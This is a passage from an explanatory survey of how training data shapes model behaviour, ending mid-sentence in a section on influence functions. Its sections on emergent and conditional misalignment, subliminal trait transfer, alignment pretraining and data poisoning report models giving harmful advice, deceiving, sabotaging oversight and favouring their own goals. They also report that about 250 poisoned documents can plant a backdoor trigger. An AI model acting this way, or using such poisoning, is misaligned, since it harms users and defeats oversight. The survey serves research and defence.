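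This is good evidence for the weak claim that most differences in behaviour come from data, at least for this measure and these tests. It doesn't support the strong claim, because effective robustness deliberately removes differences in overall accuracy, which do depend on the amount of data and the training method. Fang and colleagues also left out artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, so their result is compatible with the large differences between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. "The training distribution" is also too broad an answer to tell a developer which images to collect.

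### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether collecting images from many sources improves robustness. It trained CLIP models on data from six sources: Flickr, Shutterstock, Wikipedia, Reddit, and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Most of the training sets had 12 to 15 million images, but Wikipedia's had 5 million.

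The best source depended on the test set. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and places. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced nearly the same line. Wikipedia images, though carefully curated, did not consistently beat images from sources with minimal filtering.

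Nguyen and colleagues then combined Flickr and LAION images, keeping the total at 15 million. With half from each source, the models' line on the plot lay between the lines for the two sources alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images gave almost the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. On each test, a model trained on both sources was therefore less robust than a model of equal ImageNet accuracy trained only on the better source for that test.

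Adding a second source can still raise accuracy on the shifted test if the bigger training set moves the model far enough to the right along a lower line. But a developer who judges a new source only by the overall accuracy it adds could miss that it makes the model less robust to the change that matters.

The same study found a way to predict the effect of mixing two sources without training a model on the mixture. When the researchers averaged the outputs of a Flickr-trained model and a LAION-trained model with equal weights, the results fell on the line for a single model trained on both sources equally. A developer who has a model trained on an existing dataset can therefore estimate the effect of adding a candidate source by training a second model on that source alone and averaging the two models' outputs. The experiments used much smaller datasets than commercial models do, so a developer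 would still need to check the estimate at full scale.

### Robustness or coverage?

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training data contained many of them, which would make its success less impressive. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so sketches differ from most of what a model trained on it has seen. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images also includes drawings, paintings and clip art, so a model trained on it may have seen the "shifted" conditions before.

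In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched training sets for near-duplicates of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test of sketch recognition. They found them for 3.1% of the images in the 400-million-image version of LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model recognised about 35% of the sketches without a similar counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation does not show that similarity improved accuracy, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a look-alike on the web.

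To test how much of CLIP's robustness comes from training images that closely match the test images, researchers removed those matches from LAION and trained again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was, so the remaining data were no closer to the test than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy as CLIP on photographs would score about 14%. Close matches thus explained about 5 of CLIP's roughly 36 points of effective robustness on this test.

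Deleting training sketches that resemble the test images doesn't remove the sketch style from the dataset, because many other sketches remain. If the test contains a drawing of a particular dog, the model can still learn from drawings of cats and chairs how line drawings relate to real objects.

A year later, a team with the same lead author tried to remove the style as well (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions", a category that includes sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. They trained classifiers on these labels and set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images a classifier accepted for a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 6.4% of the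 training set from the 2023 experiment was still renditions, even after deletions for six tests at once.

They then trained CLIP on natural images alone and compared it with CLIP trained on equally large random samples of LAION. The model trained on natural images was about as accurate as the other or better on tests with photographs, but only about 0.4 times as accurate on most tests with renditions. These ratios hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

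A random sample of LAION differs from the natural set in more than its drawings, because it also contains many ambiguous images. The cleanest comparison swaps some of the natural images for renditions and keeps the total at 57 million. These are the average accuracies on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
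|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Replacing another 3 million added only 1.3 points. The random sample did almost as well with an estimated 8% to 14% clear renditions, although its ambiguous images probably helped. For this shift, a moderate share of relevant examples gave most of the benefit, and a developer can measure that share before training.

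Some ability transferred from photographs to drawings. The model trained only on natural images still recognised 17.8% of renditions, although the filter had probably missed a few drawings. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises to unfamiliar styles, but much less than researchers had assumed.

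Coverage of drawings does not explain all of CLIP's effective robustness. On tests made of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Web photographs may cover unusual angles and backgrounds better than ImageNet does, which would also be an effect of coverage, or their variety may teach features that work more widely. Separating these explanations would require removing photographs with unusual angles from the training data, as the researchers removed drawings, but those photographs are much harder to identify exactly.

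In practice, whether a model has learned a general rule or has only seen enough examples matters most for changes that nobody has foreseen. A hospital that plans to buy a new scanner can add images from that scanner to the training data. If accuracy then stays within the tolerance, the model is robust to that change by Freiesleben and Grote's definition, and how it achieved this makes no difference to the patients scanned. But a good score on scanners included in the training data is weak evidence that the model will do well on a scanner that isn't included.

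### State media in language models

A chatbot's answer to a political question may change with the language of the prompt, though a user might expect much the same answer in any language. Here the language of the prompt is the modifier, and the substance of the answer is the target that should stay stable. One possible reason for the change is that governments that control the media also influence what language models learn, because so much of the freely available text in a country's language comes from the state. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument through six linked studies, published in *Nature*.

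Their detailed case study is China. They assembled 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Matches were more common on subjects where a government wants to control the message. The rate ranged from about 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, but stayed close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather.

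Waight and colleagues report that the 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the state media figure includes text copied anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia figure includes only original pages. When they searched for copied text from both sources, using collections of similar size, state media had 12 times as many matches.

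Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of it in the models. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This suggests that the commercial training data included such text, but it does not show how much the text affected the opinions in the models' output.

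#### Changing the training data

To measure the effect on a model's answers, the researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news matched by topic and date, and on general Chinese web text without state-coordinated articles. Each version then got the same fine-tuning on English instructions and answered 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model given only the fine-tuning.

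After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 general web documents answered that it is, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Neither training on Chinese text nor training on news about the same events can therefore explain the whole change.

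The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. This study is the only one of the six that changed the training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. Unlike commercial training, however, the experiment put the state media last, and later examples tend to affect a model more than earlier ones. The experiment shows that such text can shift answers, but the size of the shift may not be the same in a model trained on those articles mixed in with trillions of other words.

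#### Comparing answers by language

The team next put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell each answer's original language. Nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5, and on average 75.3% of them judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. On questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the pattern also appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models, and it held for questions that real users had asked.

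These comparisons show that the prompt's language changes the answer, but state media may not be the reason. Chinese-language writing could be more favourable to China for other reasons, and developers might fine-tune their models differently in different languages. A general tendency towards praise in Chinese is a less likely explanation, because Chinese prompts also led several models to give more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

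The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government and its institutions more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish instead. The result is only a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write online. Co-author Margaret Roberts told Rediff that the result is not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments.

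Comparing models from different countries does not isolate the effect of training data either. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the team's questions, in both languages. But as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's home region affects the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules it must follow. The main tests of commercial models ran between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that are now old. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country studies on newer models and published the results on their companion website.

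#### Languages with little text

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues counted the state media pages in FineWeb, a family of open web corpora for training language models. They identified pages by the outlet's web address. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 0.2% of the Chinese.

The Chinese figure is far lower than the 1.64% in the *Nature* study, but the two methods count different things. Only 12% of the matching documents in the *Nature* study came from a known government or news site, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, roughly the same as the Chinese figure. The agreement may be partly luck, because the studies used different corpora and lists of outlets. Still, a search by web address can miss most of the copied text, which would remain even if a developer blocked every official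 news site.

States do not always control the content of the media they fund. In Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, state media made up about 7% and 8% of the pages, and all of it came from public broadcasters that Li and colleagues class as independent. In Uyghur, controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the corpus.

The mix of sources can also change while the collection method stays the same. Among state media pages in the English corpus, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets for every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp increase since late 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled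 outlets changed far less. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on a model's general behaviour may be small. But a developer who repeats an old crawl to update a model will get a different mix of news from the one used to train the earlier model.

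## How narrow training data changes a language model's wider behaviour

In the experiment with scripted Chinese news, the training text and the changed answers were about the same subject. Narrow training can also change a language model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training examples. A well-documented case from a commercial model involves goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says this did not look especially alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful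 and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the setting.

The instructions explained only part of the habit, so OpenAI examined the answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for a Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words.

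OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same relative proportion whether or not the instructions were present. The habit then entered the fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

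OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in Codex, its programming tool.

The root cause was therefore a reward, which affected the fine-tuning data once the model's answers were added to it. Someone who inspected only that data would have found the goblins but not the reason for them. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions is good evidence of transfer, though something else in the same training run could have contributed.

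### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

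In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment only when the training data is code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong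 ones.

The models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning alone nor the subject matter caused the effect. Betley and colleagues had run another control, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers still contained insecure code, but the resulting model did not appear misaligned on the standard questions. This suggests that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the person or assistant who would write them.

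Reinforcement learning can cause it too, even though a reward gives the model only a score and no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers and found misalignment in many fields. As with the goblins, rewarding one narrow behaviour changed others.

All of this training data was artificial. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it deceived more often and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The effect of a fine-tuning set can also depend on the model's earlier training. According to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code caused emergent misalignment in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in the versions specialised for coding.

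#### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples, mixing correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. They also took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all of its misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well.

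Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that adding good data, either during or after training on insecure code, can fail to prevent misaligned answers when a question resembles the insecure-code data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, misaligned answers to the usual questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates at 20% insecure code were 22.3% and 31.2%. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also passed the usual test but failed when the prompt included a coding cue.

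The researchers then made recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip. A cue such as fish or Python formatting works much like the background in the cow and camel photographs. It separates the good training examples from the bad ones, so a model can fit both by making its behaviour depend on the cue.

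The educational control had the same weakness, as GPT-4.1 became misaligned after that training when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. Models trained with inoculation prompting did too. This method adds a statement to the harmful examples that the behaviour is acceptable, so that a well-meaning assistant might plausibly produce it. Similar-looking instructions triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

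Given these results, a clean score on the usual questions is weak evidence that a repair worked. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible emergent misalignment in five of six models whose training data also included ordinary chat. The chat data may have prevented the misalignment, or it may have made it appear only with a cue that nobody tested. Dubiński and colleagues still see some value in these repairs because they often lower the misalignment rate even when the cue is present.

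#### Why would bad code produce bad advice?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from pretraining text, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens the ones that would produce the new examples. Imagine a model that treats each answer as the work of either a conscientious assistant, with probability 99.9%, or a malicious character, with probability 0.1%. Suppose the assistant writes unannounced insecure code 5% of the time and the malicious character 90% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by $0.90/0.05 = 18$. After three examples the odds are

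$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 18^3 \approx 5.8$$

which is a probability of about 85%. The malicious character has views about money and humanity as well as about code, so those change too. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the odds hardly change. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it explains why the same code can have different effects in different settings.

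The evidence for personas comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still passed every test question. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar features in four open models to stories about villains in web text, using the kind of attribution method that the next section examines.

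*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment from earlier training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this being the full explanation: when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Other researchers look for the cause in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because supporters of the competing accounts have tested them on different models and datasets.

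Studies are harder to compare because most use a small set of questions and reduce the answers to a single misalignment rate, which can change with the questions, the judge or the threshold. Domingues and colleagues therefore fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded questions from the same field as the training data. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but harmless answers, and models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

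### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A careful reader could find the insecure code in a fine-tuning set. But in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible trace of it. They call this subliminal learning.

In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful tendencies also passed to students through filtered data. When a user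 said she had had enough of her husband, a student replied with the advice quoted in the article's title.

#### Does the student have to start as the same model?

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, such as GPT-4.1. They also gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for a small change in the weights and a loss equal to half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, and one training step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by

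$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^{\top} s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last expression cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If $\Delta$ made the teacher favour owls, the student tends to move towards owls too. This guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. The argument applies directly to a fine-tuned teacher, but only by analogy to a teacher with an instruction in its prompt, because the prompt does not change its weights.

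*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared start matters. It used small Pythia language models, which come in versions that differ in starting weights, the order of pretraining data or both. In the table, a student counts as a clear success if it was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median rise among successes |
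|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences could pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model, but transfer was far stronger with one. That advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from its finished lists of numbers. A developer who trains a small model on a larger one's probabilities therefore can't rule out transfer just because the models have different origins. These were mostly tiny models with simple preferences, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

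#### Other conditions

The signal may be almost meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried a meaningful association, for example if a model that favours cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that teacher and student share accidental connections between animals and numbers. This would explain why earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removed the signal. But Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers and still got 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, so shuffling is not a reliable defence for every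 model.

Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lets each weight matrix change in only a few directions, instead of fine-tuning all the weights freely. The number of directions is called the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank and vanished under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setup, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

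Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that LoRA is the cause. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on the same 25,800 lists, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning. Penalties on large weight changes also increased transfer, although developers often use them to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data.

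Only the training method changed between the 3% and 87% results, which is strong evidence that the dataset alone does not determine behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples, which weakens the objection that the fully fine-tuned model needed longer training.

Not every trait transfers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that using an instructed teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed for a more complex message, "AI is superior to humans". Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues mostly chose simple traits. Their examples of harmful advice suggest that transfer is not strictly limited to simple traits, but nobody has shown how far the effect extends in commercial training.

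The risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on answers from an earlier version of the same model. Filtering these answers for visible problems may not be enough to prevent this. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he expects such accidents to be more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

If models learn characters from pretraining text, text about AI systems could affect how a model behaves when told it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved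 well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design a successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents for the situations in the first column but not for those in the second.

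| Pretraining data | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. The drop from 40% to 6% in the second column is the more convincing result, because the training data included no documents written for those questions. The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, which did not extend to the other situations.

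Companies do not release models straight after pretraining, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the prompt then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of the effect survived the later training. The model pretrained on those documents also scored about 4 points lower on average on tests of general ability.

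A reasonable objection is that a commercial developer's later training would swamp the effect. The later training in this experiment was fairly weak. It did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, whereas the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. A company that trained directly against those behaviours might bring the 34% down without any special pretraining. One result even reversed after the later training, with the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI making fewer misaligned choices than the one with ordinary pretraining.

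Tice and colleagues answer that later training may work better if the model already tends to behave well. They also cite work in which language models drifted back towards habits from pretraining when their training continued. But they acknowledge that they have not shown whether the effect would last through more extensive post-training. The experiment had one training run per model, and it tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in a real situation. Pretraining on good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

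The timing of the good documents made only a small difference. After all the later training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents were present throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in an extra stage covering the final 1%. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

### A small number of poisoned documents

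The synthetic documents were 1% of the training text, but a model can learn some behaviours from a far smaller share. An attacker who can publish text on the web may get it into a training set and implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

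Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. About 250 of them were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In separate fine-tuning experiments, success also depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

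The effect of counterexamples, described earlier for cows and camels, suggests why diluting poisoned data with ordinary documents gives so little protection. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so they provide no examples of the correct response to it, and adding more of them does little to stop the model from learning the rule. But when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly, at a speed that varied with how the poison had been arranged in training.

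The result may not extend to broader behaviour. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment on ordinary questions required about 1,500 bad health answers or 4,500 pieces of insecure code. Because the total was fixed, these experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of bad examples from that of their share. The share may still matter, because good answers to similar questions compete with bad ones, whereas ordinary web pages do not compete with a secret trigger. Dubiński and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which far fewer bad examples were enough when the test question contained a cue. Tice and colleagues leave to future work whether a fixed number of documents could change a model's general behaviour without any trigger.

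## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the training data and measured what happened to the model. A developer whose model misbehaves has to work backwards, from the behaviour to the data. OpenAI could easily search for the word "goblin", but no single word picks out the examples that make a model flatter its users or recommend risky investments. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output or behaviour.

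The estimate describes what the model would do if this example had been absent from its training. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train the model again and measure the difference. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this retraining test the gold standard but infeasible, because every example needs its own training run. Testing each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 runs, and testing pairs or groups of images would take more.

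Random seeds add a complication. Two training runs on the same data give different models, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed, so a change after removing an example may come from the new seed instead. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error. Let $w$ list the weight of each training example (1 if it is included, 0 if not), let $f(w)$ be the output of a model trained with those weights, and let $\hat{f}(w)$ be a prediction of that output. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

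$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat{f}(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the variation between seeds that nobody can predict from the data. A developer can therefore ask how removing the example would change the model on average across seeds, or hold the seed and the order of examples fixed and ask how removing it would have changed this particular model.

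### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They come from classical statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to calculate how the trained weights would respond if one example counted very slightly less, and then to extrapolate to the example not counting at all. For a model whose weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, removing the example $z$ changes the loss on a test case by approximately

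$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that case fastest. If the training example and the test case have similar gradients, lowering the loss on one also lowers it on the other, so removing the example from training raises the test loss. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, removing one example hardly moves the weights, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the estimate correspondingly small.

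A model with a single weight shows how the approximation's accuracy depends on the size of the training set. The model predicts the same length of hospital stay for everyone, and its training data are three stays of 2, 4 and 9 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 5 days. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the 9-day stay is $5-9=-4$. Removing that stay changes the weight by an estimated $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, or $-4/3$, which gives a new prediction of about 3.7 days. Retraining without it would give the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3. The estimate is poor because the removed stay is a third of the data. With 1,000 patients, the estimate would be 99.9% of the true change.

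$H^{-1}$ is the hard part to compute. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Storing it would take four exabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it would take far more computation than training did. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Ilyas and Engstrom note that influence functions are accurate for convex problems, such as linear and logistic regression, but that deep networks have no equally simple formula. The usual approximations aren't guaranteed to be accurate for deep networks.

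EK-FAC is one of the main approximations for large networks. It treats each layer separately and uses a regularity in the gradients. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is just $g\,a^{\top}$, summed over the tokens in the text. An older method, K-FAC, therefore approximates the layer's part of the Hessian by

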